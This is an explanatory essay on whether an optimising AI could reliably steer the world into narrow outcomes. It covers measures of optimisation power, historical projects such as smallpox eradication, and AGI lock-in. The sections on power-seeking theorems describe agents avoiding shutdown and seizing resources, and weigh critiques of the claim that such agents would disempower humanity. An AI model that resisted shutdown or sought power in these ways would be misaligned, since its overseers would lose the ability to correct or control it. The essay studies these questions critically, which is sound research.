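# Can an optimising AI reliably steer the future into a small target region of possible outcomes?

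## What it means to hit a small target, and how optimisation power is measured

In the theory of advanced AI, optimisation is the process of pushing the world towards outcomes that rank high by some criterion. A chess program does this to a board position, an engineer to a design, and a thermostat to a room's temperature. *Optimization*, a glossary page from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, but notes that researchers do not agree on an exact definition. Many arguments about AI's potential benefits and harms nonetheless rest on the claim that a strong enough optimiser could reliably bring about outcomes that would almost never occur without it.

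The *outcome space* is the set of ways the future could turn out, as divided up by whoever is describing it. The *baseline* is the probability each outcome would have if the agent did not act. The *target region* is the set of outcomes the agent counts as success, and it is small if its baseline probability is low. *Reliability* is the probability that the agent reaches the target region when it tries to.

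### Knowing the end without knowing the steps

The question goes back to blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, published in the autumn of 2008. In *Optimization* (2008), he considered a game against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary player can predict that Deep Blue will win, but cannot predict its moves or the final position. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop requires working through every collision. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but is confident that it will reach the airport.

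Yudkowsky thought this a remarkable position, but a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that control engineers find it quite ordinary. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, but nobody can predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The actions change with the circumstances to keep the result the same. Engineers call this *closed-loop control*, or feedback control, which means acting on repeated observation and correcting deviations as they appear. *Open-loop control* means following a plan fixed in advance without checking the results. If the driver were blindfolded and following a memorised list of turns, that would be open-loop control, and the visitor's confidence would be misplaced.

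We can distinguish a driver heading for a destination from a pinball that ends in the hole whatever path it takes by interfering with both. If the hole is covered, the ball stops somewhere else, whereas a driver who meets a closed road goes round it. To do that, the driver has to know something about the streets. Such knowledge is part of a *world model*, an agent's internal representation of how the world will respond to its actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes such a representation one of its conditions for agency, along with the ability to adapt when the relation between actions and outcomes changes. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the model covers how steering and braking alter position and speed. A thermostat needs hardly any model, only the rule that heating raises the temperature. The amount of foresight a target requires therefore varies enormously,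 and feedback can replace much of it.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation takes two ingredients, a ranking of the outcomes by the agent's preferences and a baseline probability for each. Start from the outcome the agent achieved, add up the baseline probability of every outcome ranked at least as high, and take minus the base-two logarithm of the sum:

$$\text{optimisation power}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{an outcome at least as preferred as } x)$$

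Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the size of the target region. A one-in-a-thousand result is about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million result is about 20. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses logarithms because most achievements of interest would occur far less than once in a trillion random arrangements of the same parts. The post also describes the number of bits as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by the result if they believed no optimiser was at work.

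Suppose an agent wants as many of twenty switches on as possible, and chance alone would leave each switch on or off with equal probability. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings has every switch on, so reaching it scores exactly 20 bits. If the agent gets only fifteen on, 21,700 settings are at least as good. Chance would produce one of those about 2% of the time, so the score drops to 5.6 bits. If the agent makes mistakes, so that each switch independently ends up on with a probability of 90%, it gets all twenty on about 12% of the time. A more careful agent, with a probability of 99% per switch, does so about 82% of the time.

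| Target region | Settings that qualify | Optimisation power of just reaching it | Reliability at 90% per switch | Reliability at 99% per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 on | 1 | 20 bits | 12% | 82% |
| At least 18 on | 211 | 12.3 bits | 68% | 99.9% |
| At least 15 on | 21,700 | 5.6 bits | 99% | nearly 100% |

The number of bits depends only on the target and the baseline, while reliability also depends on the agent. The same agent can hit a 5.6-bit target almost every time and usually miss a 20-bit one. Someone who set the switches by tossing coins would hit a 20-bit target about once in a million attempts, so a high score for one outcome is poor evidence that an agent can repeat it. Claims about powerful AI need to state both the bits and the reliability, because hitting a narrow target occasionally is a very different ability from hitting a broad one every time.

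The score also depends on how finely someone describes the wall, even when the wall itself is unchanged. *Coarse-graining* is describing a system by a few summary variables, so that many detailed states count as one. If the record shows only whether fifteen or more switches are on, an agent that turns on all twenty scores 5.6 bits, the same as an agent that leaves five off. If the record instead gives the number of switches on, from 0 to 20, and someone treats those twenty-one numbers as equally likely, all on is one case in twenty-one and scores 4.4 bits. Calculating the baseline probabilities for the detailed settings first, then adding them up for each summary value, avoids the second distortion but not the first.

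Outside toy cases, specifying a target depends partly on the describer's concepts. One reader of *Optimization* argued that a car-maker's concepts cover every important feature of a car, while nobody today has the concepts to describe a world that AI has remade. Yudkowsky answered that new knowledge often provides new ways to reach an old goal. For example, people now light their homes with geothermal energy, a method that no candle-maker could have described. His answer works if the goal still makes sense under the new concepts, but it is less convincing if the goal's own terms would need redefining.

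If an agent draws *n* options at random from the baseline and keeps the best, assuming it can tell which is best, its choice lies on average in the top 1/(*n* + 1) of the baseline. The agent therefore earns about log₂ *n* bits. (With a finely graded ranking and a large *n*, the exact average is about 0.8 bits more.) Reaching 10 bits this way takes about a thousand draws and 20 bits about a million, but 40 bits takes about a trillion and 100 bits about 10³⁰, which no computer will ever make. An agent whose goal is to turn on all 20 switches on a wall can earn its 20 bits with at most 20 movements by going from switch to switch, because the goal splits into parts that it can see and settle one at a time. Much of the disagreement about what AI could achieve is about how many real goals split up like that.

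### What the figure leaves out

The baseline is the weakest point of the measure, since there is no general rule for choosing it. *Optimization* notes that a Toyota Corolla contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms and that almost none of their possible arrangements is a car, so producing one is a huge feat if the baseline is a random arrangement. If the baseline is a world in which the factory is already running, the next Corolla is hardly surprising. The choice also matters for the wall of switches. If a caretaker already turns each switch on nine times in ten, the baseline probability that all of them are on is 12%, and an agent that secures this outcome scores 3 bits instead of 20. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) considers a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. The baseline could be spread evenly over all the space between the planets, over every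 outcome that releases the same energy from the fuel, or over every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. Altair concludes that the more an observer assumes about the system, the less surprising its success becomes.

Formal work has not settled on one reference point either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) surveys those in use: some authors compare an agent with one that takes no action, others with a state in which no optimisation has happened, and one proposal compares it with an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over the agent's policies (its possible rules of behaviour) and treats optimisation pressure as the freedom to move away from that distribution. The choice of reference point can greatly change the result. Random behaviour at the controls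 of a power station is much worse than inaction, so an operator who did nothing all day would appear to be a strong optimiser when compared with the uniform distribution, but would show no optimisation when compared with inaction.

Even the baseline "if the agent did not act" can be hard to define. It requires imagining a world without the agent's efforts but otherwise the same, which is easy for a chess program but hard for a government, because everyone else has planned around it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly finds that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as pursuing a goal. A measurement in bits is still meaningful, but it can support an argument only if its baseline is stated.

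The formula doesn't measure how much the agent gains, because it uses the order of the outcomes and ignores the distances between them. In *Measuring Optimization Power* Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed; forcing it to the right side counts as one bit. The discussion thread *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) opens with the opposite case, in which an AI might reach a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Such an AI would be nothing to fear. Other participants thought it a virtue that the measure ignores the size of the gain. They argued that if half of all possible solutions already achieve 99% of what anyone could want, the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, and the optimiser has done all it could. That seems right as a defence of the definition,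 but it also means that nobody can infer the size of an effect on the world from a count of bits.

The formula also doesn't account for effort. Pulling one lever connected to all twenty switches scores 20 bits, and pulling one connected to two thousand scores 2,000. Bits also add up across independent goals, so a large total may come from one very difficult achievement or many trivial ones. A participant in the 2012 thread illustrated the problem with two tasks. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, yields a given total, which only takes subtraction. The second is to find the combination of true and false values that gives a long logical formula a required result, and nobody knows a method for this that is always fast. With suitable numbers, a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, so a pocket calculator that did the first would get the same score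 as an extremely powerful machine that did the second.

Yudkowsky partly addressed this problem in *Optimization*, where he suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. A reader of that post remarked that without some such correction, the best method is usually to try everything. Defenders in the thread replied that one should score the program, hardware and deadline together as a whole system, so an exhaustive search that has not finished when time runs out scores zero. This reply is good enough for judging what a given system can bring about, because the outcome is the same whatever resources the system used. It fails for judging whether a system that hit one target could hit another, because that requires knowing how the system hit the first target and what resources it used. Dovetail reserves the phrase "optimization power" for optimisation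 per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, so two authors who use the phrase may not mean the same quantity.

*Measuring Optimization Power* also presents a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A reader objected that this repeats a familiar error with statistical significance. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome was with an optimiser present, compared with its probability without one. Suppose the agent at the wall is the careful one, right 99% of the time on each switch, and an inspector finds exactly fifteen on. That setting scores 5.6 bits, but chance produces exactly fifteen about 1.5% of the time, while the careful agent does so about once in 750,000 attempts. The inspector should therefore conclude that the agent was probably not there.

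Both *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power* concede that nobody can calculate the measure exactly for most real problems. Yudkowsky offers it as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate, like perfect Bayesian reasoning. To score an AI that aimed to bring a particular technology to market within five years, one would need the probability of that outcome in a world without the AI. If the outcome is truly rare, there are no records of similar cases from which to estimate that probability. So when an argument describes an AI steering the world into a one-in-a-trillion future, the figure is illustrative.

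### Attempts at repair

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) aims for a measure of optimisation as clean as Claude Shannon's measure of information. It makes the baseline explicit, as a default distribution over outcomes, and scores outcomes separately from actions. An action's optimisation power is the probability-weighted average score of its possible outcomes. This is an improvement because an action that usually fails no longer receives full credit for the one time it succeeds.

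Strength of preference is difficult to include in the measure. It is usually expressed with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but the zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. A measure of optimisation should therefore not change when every utility is doubled. One attempt counts utility upwards from the worst outcome and calculates what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. Another approach uses John Wentworth's translation of utilities into probabilities, and so into bits, but this only relabels units of utility as bits, so the result still changes with the unit.

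The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), explains why these attempts kept failing. It lists six conditions for a measure: it should vary smoothly, stay the same when the utilities are rescaled, stay the same when a constant is added to them all, be zero when expected utility has not changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and be an average over individual outcomes. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility with some rule for fixing the zero and the unit, so a new quantity would have to violate at least one of them.

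Yudkowsky's own measure breaks three of them: smoothness, the zero and the steady rise. With eight equally likely outcomes, an agent that does nothing and leaves the result to chance scores about 1.1 bits on average. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 6 scores 2 bits, while an even gamble between the outcomes worth 3 and 1,000 scores only 1.8, though almost anyone with those preferences would take the gamble.

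The most useful proposal in *Optimisation Measures* comes from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, and it drops the requirement that the score be an average over outcomes. Ask how far one would have to disturb the default distribution, at a minimum, to obtain an expected utility as high as the one the agent achieved. The unit of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

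$$\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{such that } q \text{ has at least the expected utility achieved}$$

Here *p* is the default distribution and *q* ranges over the alternatives. For an agent at the wall that cares only about having all twenty switches on and succeeds with probability *r*, the minimum is almost exactly 20*r* − *H*(*r*), where *H*(*r*) is the uncertainty in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability *r*. Certain success still scores 20 bits. The careful agent, which succeeds 82% of the time, scores 15.7, and the clumsy one, at 12%, scores 1.9. The measure now reflects reliability but doesn't separate it from the narrowness of the target, since 15.7 bits may be an uncertain shot at a very small target or a sure hit on a larger one. For judging claims about AI, it is better to report both reliability and target size.

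Two recent papers use baselines for other purposes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random. This tests whether a system is steering, so even an incompetent agent can score above zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a rule with adjustable power. At zero power, the distribution over states is unchanged. As power increases, probability concentrates without limit on the states the agent values most. This definition is suitable for proving what would follow from the wrong values, but it assumes the point in dispute, that optimisation power can increase without limit. Whether any physical machine can do this is an empirical question.

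### Staying on target: Flint's alternative

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without reference to improbability, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, even when disturbed on the way. The larger set is the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) illustrates the idea with a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts.

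Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess, then repeatedly measures the error and improves the guess slightly. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or go wrong if its data were changed like this. A crew of builders also recovers from interference, because if someone takes down a wall at night, they rebuild it in the morning. Billiard balls and satellites do not recover in this way. Nudging one moving ball changes where they all stop, and a satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit.

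The definition also answers an objection that Daniel Filan had raised to older ones. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a tiny part of the space they could occupy, but it would be absurd to call the cap an optimiser. Under Flint's definition, the cap is not part of an optimiser, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The lucky coin-tosser at the wall fails the definition for the same reason, since a switch that is turned off stays off.

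This difference matters when a target has to last. Suppose every switch on the wall has a 1% chance each hour of being knocked off. An open-loop agent turns on all twenty and leaves. After a hundred hours, the chance that all are still on is about two in a billion, several hundred times lower than if the switches had been set at random. A closed-loop agent that returns every hour and resets any that have fallen will have all twenty on after each visit, and will find them all still on at 82% of its visits. Both agents have the same plan and target, but the closed-loop agent also uses information about the state of the wall, and information theory limits how much control a given amount of information can provide.

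Flint describes optimising systems by three properties: robustness (how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large), duality (whether the part that optimises can be separated from the part it optimises) and retargetability (whether a tiny change can point the system at a different target). His example of a ball in a valley shows how they interact. The ball alone rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot lets the system withstand much more. But one altered bit in the robot's memory may disable it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the top, whereas such a small change would not affect the ball and valley alone. Intelligence therefore makes the system more robust to some disturbances and less robust to others. Flint adds that every system's basin of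 attraction (the states from which it moves towards its target) is limited, and a system pushed outside it no longer heads for that target.

The definition is limited as a measure. It has no unit, and it requires a target set that is small relative to the basin without saying how small, so whoever applies it must still choose the grain. It also excludes a program that solves an equation in one algebraic step, because there is no path along which to disturb it, though most people would say that the program optimises. Flint acknowledges that the underlying idea is older than the essay, since such systems are close to what mathematicians call dynamical systems with attractors. Bits measure only how small the target is. The essay adds a test of steering that a lucky outcome cannot pass, because disturbing the system shows whether anything is holding the world in the target.

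### Three questions in place of one

Whether an optimising AI can reliably steer the future into a small region is therefore several questions, and an argument can settle one without settling the others.

An agent can hit the target only if some sequence of actions open to it leads there, given the laws of physics, the time available and what other people and machines will do in the meantime. If one of the twenty switches has rusted in the off position, no agent, however intelligent, can turn them all on.

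How easily an agent can find actions that reach a small target depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose it must turn on twenty switches without knowing which position of each is "on". If each switch has its own lamp, twenty trials are enough. If a single lamp lights only when all twenty are right, a systematic search takes about half a million trials on average, and if the goal allows only one trial, the agent will almost certainly fail unless it has a world model that can predict the right settings. How far to trust such a model is disputed, given that it has to be simpler than the world it describes.

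Whether the agent can stay on course under disturbance depends on how quickly errors grow, how often it can observe the system, and whether its corrections are strong enough to undo the errors. It may also depend on whether the disturbance comes from something like the weather or from an opponent who is watching the same system.

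## The argument from human achievement, and the record of large human projects

The case that an AI could steer the world into a small target begins with people, who do it every day. A hospital or a railway would never come into existence by accident, yet its builders could not have said in advance which deliveries would be late or which workers would fall ill. If ordinary human intelligence can manage this, a greater intelligence should manage more. The argument has five premises:

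1. People already bring about outcomes that would almost never arise unaided.
2. They do so without predicting every detail.
3. There is room above human ability.
4. A planner can choose routes that tolerate error.
5. Resources and power widen the set of outcomes within reach.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Its opening premises come from Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, and the others come from later writing by him and by people who share his outlook. *Measuring Optimization Power* states the conclusion as a prediction: if an intelligence is powerful and we know something about its preferences, we should expect the world to end up in regions that it ranks higher.

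### What the premises assume

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, divides intelligence into predicting what one will observe and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen result. The driver on the way to the airport does both when she guesses that the tunnel will be jammed at five o'clock and takes the bridge. She needs to know that the tunnel will be slow, but not how many cars will be in it. So a planner can ignore details as long as they make little difference to the result, or it notices in time when they do. That condition plainly holds for driving, but it is much less clear whether it holds for a goal such as the state of the world in fifty years.

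The book relies largely on hardware to argue that abilities above human level are possible. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and a program can run as many copies at once. Programs have also long outplayed every human at chess and Go. *Steering systems*, a blog post written for readers who doubt that AI is dangerous, argues from physics instead. The laws of physics seem to allow almost any arrangement of matter, so the world is much more malleable than a chessboard. The post adds that abilities only slightly above human level may be enough for most kinds of rearrangement.

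That last step is a large one, because an arrangement that physics permits could still take a very long search to find. The post's evidence is an intuition drawn from progress in biotechnology and engineering. Its author acknowledges that other people expect nanotechnology or the manipulation of whole populations to require far more than slightly superhuman ability, and suggests that this may be the main point of disagreement. Without some estimate of how difficult such feats are, the physics establishes very little about what any particular machine could do.

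The post also sketches a machine that would do the steering, built from parts that could each be harmless alone. A world model predicts the next state and the actions available there, and an evaluation function scores states. A pruning heuristic discards unpromising actions, leaving a few to explore. A short program then searches the resulting tree of possibilities for a high-scoring state. The machine can also carry out an action in the real world and feed what it observes back into the world model, so that its predictions don't drift away from reality. The author guesses they could order something from Amazon with their eyes closed, but could not get much further without looking.

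The sketch relies mainly on pruning to make the search manageable. With ten options at each of twenty steps there are 10²⁰ paths, but if the heuristic keeps only the best two options each time, about a million remain. The sketch therefore explains how to assemble a steering machine given a heuristic that can recognise good plans, but building that heuristic is most of the difficulty. Carrying out actions during the search is also a problem, because an action in the world may rule out the other branches, whereas a chess program can explore a line of play and take it back.

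A planner can often compensate for weak predictions by choosing a plan that tolerates errors. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about 35% of the time. If the planner can make a second, independent attempt at any step that fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90% of the time. For this to work, the planner must be able to notice a failure and try again after it, and both conditions have held in at least one major human achievement.

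### Smallpox and malaria

In January 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to rid the world of smallpox within ten years. The disease was then infecting more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and foreign donors paid roughly a third of it.

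The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate 80% of the population in each affected country. In late 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for that. His team used missionaries' radios to locate cases, then vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped, although much of the population remained unvaccinated. This method, *ring vaccination*, became central to the campaign, as did surveillance, the systematic search for cases. In India, searchers went from house to house and found thousands of cases that the regular reports had missed.

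Ring vaccination is closed-loop control. Vaccinators go where new cases are found, so they don't have to predict where the disease will appear. The method also tolerates many mistakes. If each patient would otherwise infect five others, the teams need to prevent more than four of those five infections on average. At 90% prevention, each generation of cases is half the size of the last, so after ten generations a thousand cases shrink to about one. At 85% the decline is slower, but the disease still dies out.

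Several features of the virus made this possible. Almost every patient had a visible rash, no animal carried the disease, and survivors were immune. Symptoms took around two weeks to appear, and vaccination a few days after exposure could still protect someone. Once the last chain of infection ended, the disease could not return by itself, though it could still escape from a laboratory, as it did in Birmingham in 1978. In Flint's terms, the campaign had a wide basin of attraction, and its target needed very little steering to maintain.

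Malaria lacked most of these advantages. The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate it in 1955 and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, after spending much more than it later spent on smallpox. The campaign cleared the disease from several countries, but elsewhere mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, parasites evolved resistance to the drug chloroquine, and many carriers had no symptoms, which made them hard to find. *Steering systems* includes "eradicate malaria worldwide" among the instructions one might give a capable person with a computer.

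The same organisation thus succeeded against smallpox and failed against malaria, mostly because the diseases differed. Defenders of the feasibility argument can reply that a cleverer planner would have found another way to beat malaria. They may be right, since researchers later developed better drugs, treated bed nets and vaccines. But the success against smallpox does not show that equally ambitious goals are equally reachable.

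### Power without honest reports

China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was a failure of central planning by a government with enormous power. Mao Zedong and his colleagues wanted to turn a farming country into an industrial one within a few years. They set out to double steel production in the first year, and peasants melted down their tools in backyard furnaces, which produced large amounts of unusable metal.

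Local officials who reported disappointing grain harvests risked punishment, so they exaggerated. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. It based its demands for grain on the inflated figure, took far too much from the villages, and continued to export food. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

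On paper this was also closed-loop control. The government had targets, regular reports and the means to change course, but the officials who supplied the reports were afraid of the leaders who used them. The leadership's power let it attempt more, but also prevented it from getting accurate information about the results. An AI with its own sensors might depend less on frightened officials, but it would face a version of the same problem if it had to work through people, or through other AI systems that it rewarded for good results.

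### Sixteen thousand projects

The eradication of smallpox and the Great Leap Forward are famous because they are extreme, so we can't tell from them how often large plans work. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of project management, has collected better evidence. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database contains more than 16,000 projects, from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations, in over twenty fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910.

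Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published the main results in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), and summarised them for the Next Big Idea Club:

| Promise kept | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Budget | nearly 48% |
| Budget and schedule | 8.5% |
| Budget, schedule and expected benefits | 0.5% |

Gardner gives matching figures in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), where he calls the last of them "basically a rounding error". All three sources draw on the same database, so their agreement confirms only that the book's figures are reported correctly.

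The projects often hit the physical target but missed the smaller one set by their promoters' promises. Fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to budget also kept to schedule, and only about one in seventeen of those delivered the promised benefits. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence against steering. But a bridge that costs a third more than planned is still a bridge, and without its builders there would have been practically no chance of one.

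The James Webb Space Telescope hit an extremely small technical target, although it launched years late and, as strategy+business notes, went 450% over budget. Its engineers had identified 344 points at which one failure could have ended the mission, and the telescope had to unfold itself in space, where no repair crew could reach it. For even a 90% chance of getting through all 344, each must go right about 99.97% of the time. All of them went right, partly because the engineers spent money and time on testing, which added to the overrun.

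Extra money and time let a planner recover from errors, so a planner who can overspend on both will be much more reliable than one who cannot. For example, building a working telescope is far easier than building one by June for a billion dollars. Anyone making an argument about AI should therefore specify which resources the target does not limit.

The promises were often unrealistic. Flyvbjerg has argued that promoters underestimate costs and overestimate benefits to get their projects approved, and that the projects which look best on paper tend to have the largest errors in their estimates. Some of the failures in the database therefore began with the choice of target. An AI that made honest forecasts could avoid these failures, but it would do so by aiming at larger targets. The missing benefits are harder to explain this way, because they also depend on demand. A railway company can't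 make people want to travel, whereas it can pay for more workers if construction falls behind.

The kind of project also matters. In the book's figures, solar farms exceed their budgets by about 1% on average and nuclear power stations by about 120%. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, so the builders can use the first few to correct their method before installing the rest. In this respect a solar farm resembles the wall of switches.

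*On the emergence of history's reins* argues that people are good at steering on small and medium scales, as in construction or mass vaccination, but mostly do not try to steer the whole course of history and often fail when they do. Its examples of serious attempts include the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, communism and the United Nations. Some of these partly succeeded, but all had important unexpected consequences over the following decades. The essay attributes the difficulty to limited understanding, lack of interest in the distant future, and poor coordination. It describes all three as matters of degree, which AI could reduce. However, it also says that AI systems competing for narrow local goals could strengthen forces that nobody chose, leaving less room for deliberate steering than there is now.

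### Whether one intelligence can take the credit

One objection is that wealth and the cooperation of large numbers of people produced these achievements, rather than any single mind. The campaign to eradicate smallpox depended on a vaccine whose history went back to Edward Jenner's experiments in 1796, on governments that let the teams in, and on huge numbers of local workers. Foege devised ring vaccination in the field because the official plan had run into trouble. A very clever person planning alone from Geneva would probably have kept to that plan for longer.

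Defenders of the feasibility argument reply that an intelligent agent can arrange the cooperation it needs. *Steering systems* describes a hypothetical person in a room with an internet connection and written instructions to get a house built. The person needs no building skills, because they can take a remote job as a programmer and hire builders with the wages. An AI could do the same, and could also run many copies of itself. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that AI agents might coordinate more easily than the human organisations they replace.

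The reply works for goals that can be reached by buying what other people are willing to sell. But the baseline here already includes builders, banks and building regulations, so most of the optimisation happened before the person in the room sent the first email. If nobody will help with the goal, or many people will resist it, the example is much weaker evidence. Copies of the AI remove the need for willing humans only in work that software or robots can do, and a thousand copies with the same blind spot will all miss the same thing. Foege, for example, made his discovery while facing different circumstances from the planners.

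Wealth matters less than the objection implies, at least for disease, because the malaria campaign had more money and failed. Access to honest information and a target that could be reached despite mistakes seem to have mattered more.

### Whether power helps with most goals

The claim that resources and power help with almost any goal has received more mathematical attention than the other premises. The standard reference is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their model is a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

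$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a machine can press a button that shuts it down for good, or enter a corridor with nine rooms and stay in whichever it likes. Each of the ten final states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the machine is very patient, so only the final state matters. The expected value of the best of *k* such rewards is *k*/(*k* + 1), so the corridor gives the machine a power of 9/10 and the button gives it 1/2. Each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best, so entering the corridor is optimal for nine reward functions in ten.

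The theorems generalise this result. If the options one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of the options another leaves open, the first action is at least as good for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any set of beliefs about the rewards, the first action comes out ahead at least as often as the second when the rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

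An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each filled with bits. An agent can burn bits for energy and use that energy to restore burned ones. The agent wants as many unburned bits as possible in the regions it values. It will burn the bits in a region it doesn't care about if that helps elsewhere, and those in a region it cares about only a little if the gain is large enough.

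*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

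He argues that the theorems do not establish the strongest claim. They show that agents tend to keep options open or avoid shutdown, but it is a conjecture that this leads to seizing the world's resources. They treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model it with a simple kind of learning that captures only part of human thought. They also assume almost nothing about the designers, who do not pick reward functions at random. In the model with regions, designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Counting bad options also doesn't predict how an agent with moral motives will behave. A passer-by could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, but the larger number of immoral options doesn't make an immoral act likely.

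Thorstad's best example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ninety states and the corridor has nine rooms, Dreamland contains the best final state for about 91% of reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now choose to stay in Dreamland forever. If that conclusion is correct, designers can easily make an agent harmless by giving it a Dreamland. It may instead be absurd because the ninety states are much alike, in which case the count depends on which differences the agent cares about. The measure of optimisation power has the same weakness, because it also depends on which differences between outcomes are counted.

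These objections seriously weaken the prediction that AI systems will seize power, but they have much less force against the premise that power would help an agent steer, which needs only the weakest of Thorstad's three claims. Even that claim has exceptions. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. The theorems also cannot prove that steering is feasible. They establish what agents would tend to do if they already followed the best possible policy in a world they fully observed, but not whether any agent could plan that well.

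### Holding a course by copying the goal

The premises so far concern reaching a target. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could also keep the world in one for an extremely long time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They call a feature of the world locked in if its long-run state was notably uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work and describes how a dominant government could preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, give it control over the police and the military, and store copies of it in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that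 they still had the same goals.

Lock-in depends less on foresight than most plans do. The stored copies let the system correct any change in its goals, and other developments would remove the sources of change: rulers would not die, populations would be designed to agree with them, disruptive inventions would end once everything had been invented, and no rival would be strong enough to interfere. But MacAskill still expects AI to forecast environmental and political threats.

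The copying part is sound in principle. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping each year. A single copy has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years without a flip. With three copies, and a yearly check that restores any odd one out, the information is lost only if two flip in the same year, and the risk of that over a thousand years is about 0.3%. With seven copies, the risk over a billion years is only about 3%. Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 300 times less likely, so exact preservation takes surprisingly few copies.

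The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If all seven drives have the same manufacturing fault, or one enemy can reach them all, the extra copies add little protection. The calculation also assumes that the system has a separate goal that can be stored. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it has learned, the original can be preserved perfectly while its successors drift, and someone has to judge whether they still agree with it. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. The ghosts would have an answer about freedom of speech, but they might have to invent one about the rights of digital minds.

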